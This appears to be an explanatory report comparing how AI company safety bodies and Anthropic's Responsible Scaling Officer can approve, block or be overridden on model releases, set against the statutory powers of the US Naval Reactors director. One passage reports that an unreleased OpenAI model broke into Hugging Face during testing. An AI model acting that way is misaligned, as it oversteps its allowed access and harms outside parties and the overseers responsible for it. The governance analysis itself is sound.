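# Decision rights of AI company safety bodies compared with the Naval Reactors director

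## What is a decision right, and which bodies are compared here?

Several companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models, have given a person or group the job of judging whether a new model is safe enough to train, use or release. At Anthropic, one officer does this. OpenAI has an internal advisory group and a board committee, Google DeepMind has several councils, and Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint board. These bodies look similar from outside, because in each of them experts read test results and give a view, but they differ in what happens when that view is unfavourable and the company's leaders want to go ahead anyway.

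The US Navy has faced a version of the same problem since the 1950s. Its submarines and aircraft carriers run on nuclear reactors, and one official, the director of Naval Reactors, is responsible for reactor safety. Congress has written the director's powers into law. The AI companies mostly wrote their own arrangements and can rewrite them, so the director's post is a fairly stable basis for comparison.

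A decision right is a recognised power to make, or take part in making, a given kind of decision. Recognition distinguishes it from influence. A respected engineer may sway every launch meeting without having a decision right, because nobody is obliged to wait for the engineer's opinion. The right applies only to that kind of decision, so a person with the final say on releases may have no say over training.

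### Kinds of right, and ways around them

An advisory right is the right to be heard before someone else makes a decision. For example, residents have an advisory right if their town council must consult them before closing a library but can close it even if they object.

An approval right goes further, because the action is not allowed until the holder agrees. For example, if a club's bank account requires two signatures, a cheque with only one is invalid.

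A blocking right is the power to stop or delay an action that others want to take. For example, a health inspector can keep a new restaurant from opening even if the owner objects.

Approval and blocking rights overlap, but they are easiest to tell apart by what happens when the holder does nothing. An action that needs approval can't go ahead until the holder approves it, whereas someone with only a blocking right must hear of the plan in time to object. An approval right normally includes the power to block, but a body that "approves" an action in a company document may not have that power. For example, an office may ask managers to approve expense claims but also let the finance director pay a claim that a manager has refused, so the managers can't block claims.

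A stop-work right is the power to halt an activity already under way, such as a training run or a reactor's operation. It needs separate attention because the person who can permit an activity to start is often not the person who can order it to stop, and sometimes nobody clearly has the power to stop it.

Even a strong decision right can be overridden or bypassed. In an override, a higher authority reverses the decision, as when a head teacher cancels a detention that a class teacher has given. In a bypass, someone goes ahead without putting the matter to the body that should have reviewed it, as when a homeowner knocks down a wall without applying for the permit. A body that is safe from overrides can still be easy to bypass. An override leaves behind a decision and a person who reversed it, whereas a bypass leaves no decision to look up, and the reviewers may learn of the matter only later,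 or never.

### The bodies

Naval Reactors is a joint office of the US Navy and the Department of Energy. It is responsible for naval nuclear propulsion, and its director runs the whole programme. The office dates from the late 1940s, when Hyman Rickover, then a Navy captain, began the work that led to the first nuclear submarine.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member responsible for carrying out its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The policy is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, and its first version dates from September 2023. The RSO post existed by October 2024, when Anthropic named its co-founder and chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, to succeed another co-founder, Sam McCandlish. Anthropic's board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which has no financial stake in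 the company and helps choose the board, also have roles in the policy.

OpenAI has two safety bodies at different levels. It created the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) in December 2023, in the trial version of its policy on severe risks from its most capable models. The second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes the SAG as an internal group of company leaders from different departments. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. OpenAI announced the SSC in May 2024 (OpenAI, 2025) and later made it an independent oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members named then were the chief executive of Quora, a retired Army general and a former general counsel of Sony.

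Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, spreads the work over more groups. Its *Responsibility & Safety* page describes a "longstanding" Responsibility and Safety Council, chaired by two executives, that checks research, projects and collaborations against Google's published AI principles. A separate AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, deals with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. That council was active by April 2025, when Google DeepMind (2025) described it as analysing risks and recommending safety measures. Google (2026) describes two more groups: a Launch Review forum inside Google DeepMind, which "approves model releases", and an AGI Futures Council of senior Google managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

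Microsoft and OpenAI share the Deployment Safety Board (DSB). Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, has written that the two companies established the board's processes in 2021 to review models before release. They agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review, either before a model's first release or before its use in further products.

### Five questions for every body

The titles of these bodies are a poor guide to their decision rights. A "council", "board" or "officer" may have a veto or only the right to attend meetings. The comparison therefore uses the same five questions for each body.

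1. What does it rule on? One body may judge how dangerous a model is, another whether the safeguards are good enough, and another whether the model goes out. Finding the safeguards inadequate and keeping the model off the market are separate acts, and a company can give them to different people.

2. At what stage? A model passes through training and testing, then often through internal deployment, which means use inside the company that built it, before any public release. Harm can come early. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during testing. A power limited to stopping public releases could not have prevented that.

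3. Does its "no" hold without anyone else's agreement? This question separates advice from blocking. It is hardest to answer where two people decide together. If both must agree before a release, either one can stop it. If both must agree before a delay, neither can stop it alone, and a rule that simply names two decision-makers may leave open which of these it means.

4. Who can reverse, bypass or replace it? Replacement is easy to forget. A chief executive who has no right to overrule a safety officer may still have the right to appoint a different one, and both of them will know it during the argument.

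5. Is the power known to have been used? Long disuse is hard to interpret. It may mean that engineers fix problems before anyone has to refuse, or that the holder has never dared.

### The test case

Most of these questions come up in one imagined dispute. A company has finished training a model and plans to release it in a week. Its safety body has read the test results and finds the safeguards inadequate because, for example, a patient user can still persuade the model to help with a biological weapon. The chief executive has read the same results, disagrees, and wants to keep the release date. Does the company release the model?

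The case shows the difference between an adviser and the holder of a veto only because the chief executive disagrees. When a chief executive accepts a warning and postpones the launch, both achieve the same result, and an observer cannot tell which kind of body gave the warning. The case also assumes good faith on both sides, so nobody hides the results and the chief executive sincerely believes the safeguards are adequate. Bypass, where a chief executive never sends the model for review, is a different problem, and a body that does well in an open dispute may handle it badly.

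A body with no right to refuse a launch may still have a right to ask for more tests, and with the launch only seven days away, such a request could make the company miss its date. That power to delay ends if the tests come back and the chief executive is still unpersuaded. The case therefore has to continue past the launch date, to show whether the body can still refuse in the second week and in the tenth.

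In the naval version, the director of Naval Reactors judges a submarine's reactor unfit to operate a week before the submarine is due to sail. The admirals who need it at sea disagree, and the question is whether it sails.

Both versions have a finished machine, a date, an expert who refuses and someone senior with honest reasons to go ahead. But an AI company's chief executive often employs the people who are refusing, and the law determines whether the admirals have any similar authority over the director. The two cases also differ in how far a mistake can be undone. The Navy can order a submarine back to port. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot undo what users have already done with it. If it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), it cannot recall the copies.

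### What the evidence can show

The main evidence of the Naval Reactors director's decision rights is statute, which is public and binds both the Navy and the Department of Energy. Neither can amend it without Congress.

For the AI companies, the evidence is mostly their own policies, and a policy is good evidence only for its date. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. On 2 December 2026, the policy's web page still listed version 3.4, in force since 8 July, as the latest (Anthropic, 2026). According to Constantin, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, so the powers described in the April 2025 text may soon change.

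Some documents fall between law and company policy. OpenAI chose the wording of its *Frontier Governance Framework*, but it wrote the document to meet the requirements of a California statute on frontier AI and to serve as its public summary under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models.

Contracts are relevant to a joint body like the DSB because they can bind two companies to each other, which one company's policy cannot do. Companies seldom publish them in full. Sworn testimony can reveal events that no company would have publicized, and witnesses risk prosecution if they lie. But it leaves gaps, because witnesses answer only the questions lawyers ask. They often testify years after the events, and some have grievances. Press reports appear soonest but vary the most in reliability, since some rest on documents and others on anonymous sources.

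None of the written sources can establish by itself how people use a right. For example, the change log in Anthropic (2026) includes an October 2024 account of several lapses in the policy's first year. The company had finished one round of model tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. The company judged the risk minimal, and the lapses do look minor, but staff did not fully follow rules that were in force. Outsiders know this because the company chose to publish it.

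Reports that a body did its job need the same care. Microsoft has written that it and OpenAI used the DSB's review process on several frontier models, including GPT-4. This is evidence that reviews took place, but it does not establish that the board ever refused a release or that a refusal would have stopped one.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause is strong evidence that Anthropic can stop releases, but much weaker evidence that the RSO can, because a chief executive who wants a pause doesn't need anyone's veto to get one.

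## What can the Naval Reactors director decide, and who can overrule the director?

Published law covers most of this question. An executive order and two short statutes put the director in charge of every reactor in the US fleet, from early research to disposal, and also make the director responsible for reactor safety. Two secretaries from different departments must agree to end the director's term early. Admiral William Houston has held the post since 10 January 2024.

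### The order and the statutes

The director's powers come from Executive Order 12344, which President Ronald Reagan signed on 1 February 1982 (Reagan Library, 1982). An executive order is a president's written instruction to the government, and any later president can usually cancel it. But in October 1984 Congress passed a defence act with a section that kept this order in force until another law changed it, so since then no president has been able to cancel it alone.

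In December 2025 Congress moved the rule that keeps the order's provisions in force from section 2511 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, the official collection of federal statutes, to Title 10, which covers the armed forces. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025) still cites the old section in its public overview. The new version, in the U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025), is a single sentence that keeps the provisions in force "until changed by law". Editors' notes elsewhere in the U.S. Code describe the old section as "repealed and restated", so the director's powers did not change.

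The other statute dates from 1999, when Congress created the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that manages nuclear weapons. Under section 2406 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, the director also serves as the NNSA's Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors, with all the responsibilities in Reagan's order.

### One director for two departments

Naval Reactors belongs to both the Department of the Navy and the Department of Energy because Congress in the 1940s gave a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, sole responsibility for developing atomic energy, so the Navy could not build a reactor without it. The Department of Energy later took over the commission's half of the office. Reagan's order requires the same person to head both halves, so an admiral who dislikes a decision by the Navy half cannot get an independent second opinion from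 the Department of Energy half.

The director must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion. Civilians and serving or retired naval officers are eligible, but all eight directors so far have been naval officers. The order requires that an officer appointed as director be nominated for the rank of four-star admiral.

The Navy Secretary, acting through the Secretary of Defense, appoints the director for the Navy, and the Energy Secretary does so for the energy department. Both appointments need the president's approval. The order does not mention the Senate, but the Senate also has a role because it votes on promotions to admiral. It confirmed Houston about six months after his nomination, according to Defense Daily's *Houston Confirmed By Senate To Lead Naval Reactors*. In the meantime, one senator was blocking all military promotions in a dispute over the Pentagon's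 travel expenses policy.

The director's term is eight years. NASA (2003), a study of Naval Reactors for lessons applicable to human spaceflight, described it as the longest chartered term in the US military. It is as long as two full presidential terms, so most directors will serve under more than one president. Of the six directors who followed Rickover and have since left, four served for about eight years and Kinnaird McKee served for nearly seven. The sixth, John Richardson, left after less than three years to become Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's most senior officer, which shows that a promotion can end a term early without anyone dismissing the director.

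The director reports directly to the Chief of Naval Operations and, through the NNSA's Administrator, to the Energy Secretary. However, the U.S. Code's *Administrator for Nuclear Security* excludes the director's functions under Executive Order 12344 from the Administrator's authority. Congress placed the NNSA's deputies for weapons programmes and for nonproliferation under the Administrator's "authority, direction, and control", but left that phrase out of the section on the deputy for naval reactors, who is the director.

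The director also has the right to advise the Navy Secretary and the Energy Secretary directly. If the Chief of Naval Operations rejects a warning about a reactor, the director can take it to both secretaries without asking permission.

### What the director decides at each stage

The order lists the director's duties in each department, and the two lists overlap. In the Navy, the director supervises "all technical aspects" of nuclear propulsion work. In the energy department, the director carries out the naval reactor functions and directly supervises the laboratories. The table sorts these duties by stage.

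| Stage | What the director does | Decides, concurs or advises |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Supervises the Bettis and Knolls laboratories, which work only on naval reactors | Decides |
| Design | Sets requirements and approves the final design of the propulsion plant | Decides |
| Procurement | Sets specifications for reactor equipment and oversees its purchase | Decides for the plant, but not whether to buy the ship |
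| Construction and testing | Oversees inspection, testing and certification of the plant, with staff in the shipyards | Decides |
| Training | Supervises the nuclear schools and the training reactors | Decides |
| Choice of personnel | Agrees, or refuses to agree, to the people who will supervise, operate or maintain reactors | Concurs |
| Operation | Sets operating procedures and enforces safety standards | Decides how crews run the reactor, but not where the ship goes |
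| Maintenance and refuelling | Sets the technical requirements and oversees the work | Decides |
| Disposal | Oversees the removal and disposal of the plant and its fuel | Decides |

The director is more than an adviser at each of these stages, although the order mostly uses the terms "responsibility" and "supervision" and never states that the director's decisions are final. In practice, this wording seldom matters inside the programme. According to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, its headquarters staff make all major technical decisions on design, procurement, operations, maintenance, training and logistics.

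"Concurrence" means agreement. The order uses the same word for the two secretaries' joint power to end the director's term, which neither can use alone. For personnel, concurrence is what this report calls an approval right. The director can block the Navy from putting an officer in charge of a reactor, but can't install one against the Navy's wishes.

The director's control is tighter when officers first apply. NASA found that at least two senior engineers interviewed every officer who applied to operate reactors, and that the director then interviewed the applicant and made the final decision. The practice continues, and in April 2026 Admiral William Houston told a Senate subcommittee that he personally interviewed hundreds of officer candidates (*Statement of Admiral William Houston*, 2026). To qualify as engineering officers, those he accepts must pass an examination that headquarters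 sets. To command a nuclear-powered ship, they must also complete a headquarters course on running its reactor.

The director can advise on larger questions but does not decide them. For example, the administration and Congress decide whether to buy the Navy's planned new battleship, though the director can explain what the reactor suppliers can manage. The House Armed Services Committee Democrats' *Opening Statement* objects to the ship's cost and unfinished design, and notes that the Navy's shipbuilding plan states it will be nuclear-powered. A House committee has asked the Navy Secretary and the director to report by 1 March 2027 on how the Navy could build it without disrupting other nuclear-powered ships, according to The War Zone's *Legislators Demand Navy Prove Trump Class Battleships Won’t Sink U.S. Nuclear Shipbuilding*.

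The director also depends on Congress for money. In the same Senate statement, Houston asked for funds to replace an ageing site in Idaho where engineers examine used reactor cores. He warned that without those examinations, the Navy might have to restrict its ships when problems came up.

### The reactor and the ship

The order gives the director no command over ships. A submarine's captain answers to the fleet for where the submarine goes and what it does, but follows the director's rules for running the reactor. Houston described the plants as "entrusted to our military leaders and commanding officers".

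When NASA studied the programme, captains nevertheless wrote to the director every three months while their ships were operating and every month during maintenance. After a serious reactor problem, the captain had to send a separate report straight to the director. Such reports make it harder for the fleet to keep a problem from Naval Reactors, because the officer who knows most about it must write regularly.

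The director also joins sea trials, the test voyages a new ship makes before the fleet takes it over. Houston led the trials of two submarines in 2025 and took part in a trial of the aircraft carrier *John F. Kennedy* in early 2026. These trips let the director watch the reactor run under real conditions while the shipyard is still available to fix it.

The director's safety authority covers only the reactor. Other Navy offices deal with flooding, weapons accidents and fire, so a submarine with a sound reactor may still be unfit to sail for reasons outside the director's authority. For the reactor itself, the director's office both sets the technical rules and checks that people follow them.

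### Builder and judge in one office

The Naval Reactors director runs the programme that designs and maintains the reactors and also judges whether they are safe, whereas safety inspectors usually work for someone other than the builder.

NASA found no separate safety office with a veto at Naval Reactors. The head of the reactor safety section was one of about 25 section heads who reported to the director. The section analysed possible accidents and reviewed other engineers' proposals. It had no equipment to manage, so it was under less pressure to lower technical standards to cut costs. But its view counted the same as any other section's. If it objected to a new pump, for example, and the managers couldn't settle the argument, the director decided.

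Most technical decisions took the form of a letter. The responsible engineer wrote it and sent copies to every section with an interest in the matter. Reviewers had to be satisfied that the proposal was sound in their own field and suitable overall. The director received a copy on pink paper and could put the letter on hold, so that nobody could send it until the director cleared it. Engineers who still disagreed wrote a dissent, and the director then asked for more analysis or made a decision. The two laboratories had to make their recommendations without first asking headquarters what it wanted them to recommend.

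The argument for combining the two jobs is that an office in charge of its own projects can stop budgets and deadlines from weakening safety decisions. Rickover also argued that unless you could point to the one person responsible when something went wrong, nobody had ever really been responsible. A director who holds both jobs and approves a bad reactor can't blame a separate safety department for passing it.

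The objection to this combination is that a director who has spent years developing a reactor has reasons to believe it is safe. The written dissents and independent recommendations reduce that risk, but the director still rules on them. NASA did not treat the arrangement as a simple model. The options it drew from the study included strengthening its independent safety organisations and giving them a larger role in critical decisions. Naval Reactors reports that it has never had a reactor accident, but that record alone does not show that the combination is the reason.

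The combination affects how a refusal works, because the director is in charge of the reactor and can order a fault repaired. An outside reviewer who finds a fault has to persuade or stop the people in charge.

### Regulators that review but do not license

Unlike a company running a commercial power reactor in the United States, the Navy doesn't need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for its ships' reactors. Under Reagan's order, the director writes and enforces the safety standards for naval reactors, including those that protect the public and the environment.

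Naval Reactors writes a classified safety analysis for each new type of plant, and the NRC and its advisory committee on reactor safety review it, according to NASA. The reviewers may find errors or press for changes, but the NRC does not license these plants, so it cannot withhold a licence if the director disagrees.

Some other outside bodies mainly receive information from the programme. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program has sent its annual reports on radiation and the environment to the NRC's chairman. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2003), which oversees safety at the energy department's defence nuclear sites, thanked an earlier director for similar reports and praised the programme's commitment to protecting the public.

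The federal Environmental Protection Agency and state regulators look more closely, inspecting the programme's laboratories and training reactors under air, water and waste laws. When Naval Reactors finished its work at three shipyards, the agency and the states made their own checks before agreeing that others could use the sites without restriction. In 1991 Congress's auditors read more than 1,700 of the programme's 12,000 reports on mishaps at its land-based reactors and found mostly minor events, such as blown fuses and loose wires. These checks make it harder to hide a problem, but the Navy still decides whether to start or stop a ship's reactor.

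### Who can remove or overrule the director

The order lets the Navy Secretary and the Energy Secretary end the director's term early, or extend it, if both agree. A Navy Secretary who is angry about a delayed submarine therefore has to persuade the Energy Secretary, whose department doesn't operate submarines, to remove the director.

The order doesn't require the secretaries to prove misconduct, hold a hearing or tell Congress before removing the director. Both secretaries work for the president, who could ask them to agree to the removal and replace one who refused. The Navy's agreement doesn't have to come from a permanent secretary. In November 2026 Hung Cao was acting secretary and was making senior appointments, as Seapower Magazine reported in *Acting SECNAV Appoints Rear Adm. Jonathan Rucker to Lead PAE Maritime* (2026).

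It is less clear who can reverse a single decision without removing the director. The order sets out no appeal procedure. It requires the Navy Secretary to give the director responsibility for reactor safety, so the Chief of Naval Operations can't reassign that job to another admiral. But the Chief of Naval Operations is still the director's superior officer, and the Navy Secretary ranks above both. The order does not specify whether either can overrule the director on a particular reactor.

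A general rule in the U.S. Code places every NNSA officer under the direction of the Energy Secretary, acting through the Administrator. That gives the Secretary a claim to overrule the director, but it is hard to reconcile with a separate rule that keeps naval reactors outside the Administrator's authority. The Secretary can't resolve this conflict by reorganizing the NNSA, because the law bars the Secretary from abolishing or altering its parts except in specified cases.

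The president is commander in chief and can presumably order a ship to sea over the director's objection, but can't abolish the director's powers by executive order. Congress can abolish them by passing a law, and it can also withhold the programme's money.

### Rickover's retirement

Hyman Rickover ran the naval reactor programme for more than 33 years. Much of his power was personal. Close allies in Congress helped him rise to full admiral, and the Navy could not remove him through its ordinary procedures. John Lehman, Reagan's first Navy Secretary, wanted him out, and the administration declined to extend his service. Rickover left against his will on 1 February 1982, in his eighties.

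Reagan signed Executive Order 12344 the same day, and Admiral Kinnaird McKee took over as director. The order's stated purpose was to preserve the programme's "basic structure, policies, and practices". McKee could not inherit Rickover's friendships in Congress, but the order gave him, in writing, the two posts, the access to both secretaries and the say over personnel. Six more directors have since held the same posts and powers.

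The order also restricted Rickover's successors, who cannot stay for 33 years as he did unless the two secretaries keep extending their terms. The government thus ended Rickover's hold on the programme and made the director's office more secure, first by order and then, in 1984, by statute.

Rickover had an exceptional reputation and strong support in Congress, but he still lost the job of director when an administration was determined to replace him. He left before the present rules on removal applied to anyone, so his case does not test them.

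### How the office uses its power to refuse

The director exercises much of the power to refuse long before a ship has a sailing date. An applicant whom the director rejects in the interviews never operates a naval reactor, whatever the rest of the Navy thinks of that officer. Through the pink copies, the director can also put a hold on a technical instruction, which stops it from reaching a shipyard or a crew.

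Admiral Frank Bowman, the director at the time of NASA's study, held that people must follow procedures strictly, and must stop and rework a procedure if it did not match the conditions. A sailor or shipyard worker who stops work for this reason is applying the programme's standing rule and doesn't need a new decision from the director.

Most of these refusals affect people who work for the director or hope to, so they are weaker evidence of what happens when a fleet commander wants a ship at sea and the director objects. There may be little public record of such disputes, because most of the programme's technical requirements are secret.

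### The naval test case

In the naval version of the test case, the director and the admirals disagree over a submarine due to sail in a week. The order does not explicitly allow the director to forbid a ship to sail, but it does give the director authority over nearly everything the ship needs to sail on nuclear power.

The dispute is easiest for the director if the submarine is in a shipyard. The director is in charge of inspecting, testing and certifying the plant, and has staff on site. The shipyard can't properly finish the job until Naval Reactors accepts the work, so the submarine stays in the yard.

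If the submarine is already in service and waiting at its base, the fleet commands it and could order it to leave. But the captain has trained under the director's programme, has to follow its operating procedures and regularly writes to the director. Obeying the fleet would mean running the reactor against the judgement of the office responsible for its safety. The executive order makes the director responsible for operating procedures and for enforcing safety standards, which gives the director a strong legal basis for telling the captain to keep the reactor shut down. The fleet's admirals have no matching authority over the reactor.

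They would probably take the argument to the Chief of Naval Operations. The director can go to the Navy Secretary and the Energy Secretary on the same day. If the Chief of Naval Operations orders the director to give way, the legal position becomes uncertain, for the reasons above. If the director still refuses, the president can overrule the director, or the two secretaries can agree to end the director's term. A permanent successor would need the right technical background and the president's approval, and would be hard to find within a week.

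The submarine therefore most likely misses its date. The director's refusal doesn't expire, so it can stand until engineers fix the fault or someone above the director intervenes. By the tenth week, the secretaries would have had time to choose another director, who would then have to decide whether to approve the same reactor. The order has no exception for war or emergency, but in a war the president would have much stronger reasons to intervene.

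The director is harder to bypass than a reviewer who sees only what managers choose to send. Naval Reactors already has people in the shipyard, receives letters from the captain and sets the procedures the crew uses each day. The admirals could try to sail without asking the director, but they would need the cooperation of a crew that the director's programme selected and trained.

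## What can Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer decide?

Anthropic's policy gives the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) the right to approve decisions about developing and releasing models. The chief executive shares the final decision, and the policy has no rule for what happens when the two disagree. It also gives the RSO no fixed term and no protection against dismissal. The Naval Reactors director, by contrast, has an eight-year term, and two secretaries must agree to end it early.

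### The six duties

In version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic lists six duties for the RSO and leaves room for others.

| Duty | What the RSO can do | Kind of right |
|---|---|---|
| Propose updates to the policy | Put changes to the board, together with the chief executive | Shares the right to propose, but the board decides |
| Approve relevant development and deployment decisions | Agree, or refuse to agree, to building or releasing a model | Approval |
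| Review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships | Check whether a deal is consistent with the policy | Advisory |
| Oversee how the company carries out the policy | Check, among other things, that the work has enough resources | Oversight, with no stated control of a budget |
| Receive reports of possible breaches | Look into them and respond | Shared with at least one other executive |
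| Interpret the policy | Settle what its terms mean in a particular case | Decides |

The approval duty is the strongest. It covers development as well as release, so an RSO can object before a model is finished. But the approval is based on the company's risk assessments under the policy, which deal with catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, so the policy gives an RSO no grounds to block a model for political bias. The duty also applies only to "relevant" decisions, and the policy doesn't define "relevant".

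The contract duty is weaker because the RSO reviews contracts but doesn't approve them. If a contract promised a customer Anthropic's next model by a certain date, the RSO could warn that the promise would make it expensive to hold the model back, but the policy doesn't require anyone to change the contract.

The duty to interpret the policy carries a good deal of power because many of its terms are vague. For example, Anthropic must publish a separate risk analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, and someone has to decide which models qualify. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz expects the company to decide such questions by how dangerous a model seems. On this view, Anthropic would find a way around a threshold that a harmless model had technically crossed, and would treat an obviously risky model as if it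 had crossed one.

### How the post has changed, and who has held it

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy, from September 2023, committed Anthropic to appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). It also committed the company to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models, a promise Anthropic has since dropped.

Version 2.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in October 2024, expanded the RSO's duties. It also moved away from having the board approve the company's model tests in advance, because the best tests changed too often to make this practical. This shifted some of the technical judgement from the directors to staff.

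Anthropic kept the post in version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025. At the time, the company's written standard required each model to be far enough from a defined level of danger, or the next level of safeguards to be in place. If those safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. An RSO could therefore justify a refusal by pointing to a missing safeguard.

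Version 3.4 relies more on judgement. The chief executive and the RSO decide whether the risk assessment is adequate, and the company explains why it believes the benefits justify the risks. If the chief executive thinks they do and the RSO disagrees, neither has clearly broken a rule, so the RSO has to win an argument that a checklist might previously have settled.

Both co-founders Anthropic has named as RSO had senior technical jobs. Sam McCandlish was chief technology officer when Anthropic announced the handover to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer. As at Naval Reactors, the person who judged the product also helped lead the work of building it. But the director of Naval Reactors runs the whole programme, whereas Anthropic's chief science officer does not run the company.

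A co-founder is harder to sideline than a recently hired safety manager. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, describes a special share that the seven co-founders will control together. After the sale, that share will carry 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. An RSO who is one of the seven would have a say in how the group uses those votes.

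That influence belongs to the person rather than the post, much as Hyman Rickover's friendships in Congress were his own. Anthropic could give the job to an ordinary employee without changing the policy. A co-founder also has a lot to gain from the company's success, which could make it harder to refuse a profitable release.

### How a Risk Report gets its approval

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the catastrophic risks from its models. The report covers every model the public can use and some that only staff can. It describes what the models can do, what safeguards they have and how much risk remains.

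Anthropic's experts assess the risks and write a draft. Other staff then criticise it, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The experts may revise the draft in response. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August 2026 also list a review by Claude, the company's own model, of one of the assessments. Mowshowitz noted a concern in Claude's review that developers who know what the company's tests measure may end up improving the scores without making the model safer.

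The report then goes to the chief executive and the RSO for "final review and approval". They also receive the internal criticism, so the authors can't hide an objection by leaving it out of the report. The two executives make what the policy calls "the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that depend on it.

After approving the report, the two executives must promptly send it, their decisions and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). Ordinarily, then, the directors and trustees learn of a decision after the executives have made it. They can object, but the company doesn't have to wait for their answer.

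Employees provide another check. At least 200 of them receive the full report, and the rest of the regular staff receive a version with few redactions. All regular staff were entitled to the full report until July 2026, when Anthropic narrowed the group because some of the information was too sensitive to share across a growing company.

This procedure doesn't cover every launch. Anthropic releases models more often than it publishes Risk Reports, and the policy doesn't require a new report for each model. If a new model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, the company must publish a separate, shorter analysis at release. But the approval steps apply to Risk Reports, and the policy doesn't name anyone who must approve the shorter analysis.

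The RSO's general duty to approve deployment decisions would cover a launch between reports. The policy lists that duty under the RSO alone and doesn't mention the chief executive, so the RSO's right to approve such a launch is, if anything, slightly clearer than the right to approve the reports.

### When other companies' models are just as dangerous

Marginal risk arguments require more approvals. In these, a company argues that its model adds little danger because other developers' models already pose similar risks. For example, if three rival models can already help an amateur make a poison, a fourth may not make an attack much more likely.

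Even if the argument is correct, every company can make it about the others, so the total risk could become very high without any company believing it had added much. Anthropic's policy therefore requires its reports to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal risk is small.

If Anthropic judges the industry's overall risk to be high and relies partly on a marginal risk argument to justify going ahead, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve the Risk Report.

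This is the only case in which the trustees, who don't work for the company, must approve the Risk Report itself. Even if the chief executive and the RSO agree, they can't go ahead under the policy if the trustees refuse.

The policy doesn't specify who decides whether the argument plays a major role. The RSO has a good claim to, because the RSO's duties include interpreting the policy. An RSO who was failing to persuade the chief executive could therefore try to rule that the case depended on marginal risk, which would bring in the board and the LTBT. The chief executive might dispute the ruling, and the policy doesn't provide for that either.

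The board and the LTBT approve the Risk Report, not each release. If Anthropic justified a launch between reports with a marginal risk argument, it's unclear whether the company would need their approval first.

### If the chief executive and the RSO disagree

The policy assigns the final decision to "the CEO and RSO", with no casting vote if they disagree and no appeal to the board. It also doesn't specify who appoints or can dismiss the RSO, how long the job lasts or what qualifications it needs.

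On one reading, each of the two approvers has a veto, because a report that needs both approvals hasn't been approved, in the ordinary sense of the word, if one of them refuses. The policy's wording elsewhere supports this reading. Certain reports need an outside review if "the RSO, CEO, Board, or LTBT" judges them to be "significantly redacted", so any one of the four can trigger the review. The approval step uses "and" instead of "or", which suggests that one person's agreement isn't enough.

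The RSO's separate duty to approve deployment decisions also suggests that the RSO can refuse, since it would be odd if the RSO had to approve every decision the chief executive had made.

On the other reading, the chief executive prevails. The policy treats the two as a single decision-maker and seems to be written for cases where they agree. If they disagree, ordinary company practice applies, under which the chief executive runs the company and the RSO is a member of staff. A chief executive could listen to the RSO, decide to release the model anyway and argue that the policy never gave the RSO the final decision.

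The policy's wording better supports the reading that the RSO has a veto. However, the policy doesn't say who chooses the RSO. If the chief executive does, as is likely, a veto would last only until the chief executive appointed someone else. The new RSO could start the same day, because the policy requires no particular training or outside approval. The board might object, but the policy doesn't give it a vote on the replacement.

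Even a full veto would work better against some decisions than others. If Anthropic hasn't released a model and the two disagree, the model stays unreleased. If the public is already using the model and the RSO wants to withdraw it, the same rule could keep it available, because withdrawal might need both of them to agree. The policy doesn't settle this, though an RSO could argue that continuing to offer the model is itself a deployment decision that needs approval.

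### What the board and the trust gained in 2026

Since version 3.2 of the policy, released in April 2026, the LTBT can ask for an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, and Anthropic must arrange it. The trust must approve the reviewers Anthropic chooses, who can't have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to anyone there. The same version formally requires Anthropic to brief the trustees regularly on training, testing, safeguards and risks.

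The right to request a review doesn't include the right to delay a release. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the LTBT receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. Ordinarily, the chief executive and the RSO have already approved the report by then. Anthropic wants to work towards finishing outside reviews before the board and the LTBT consider a report, but doesn't require this.

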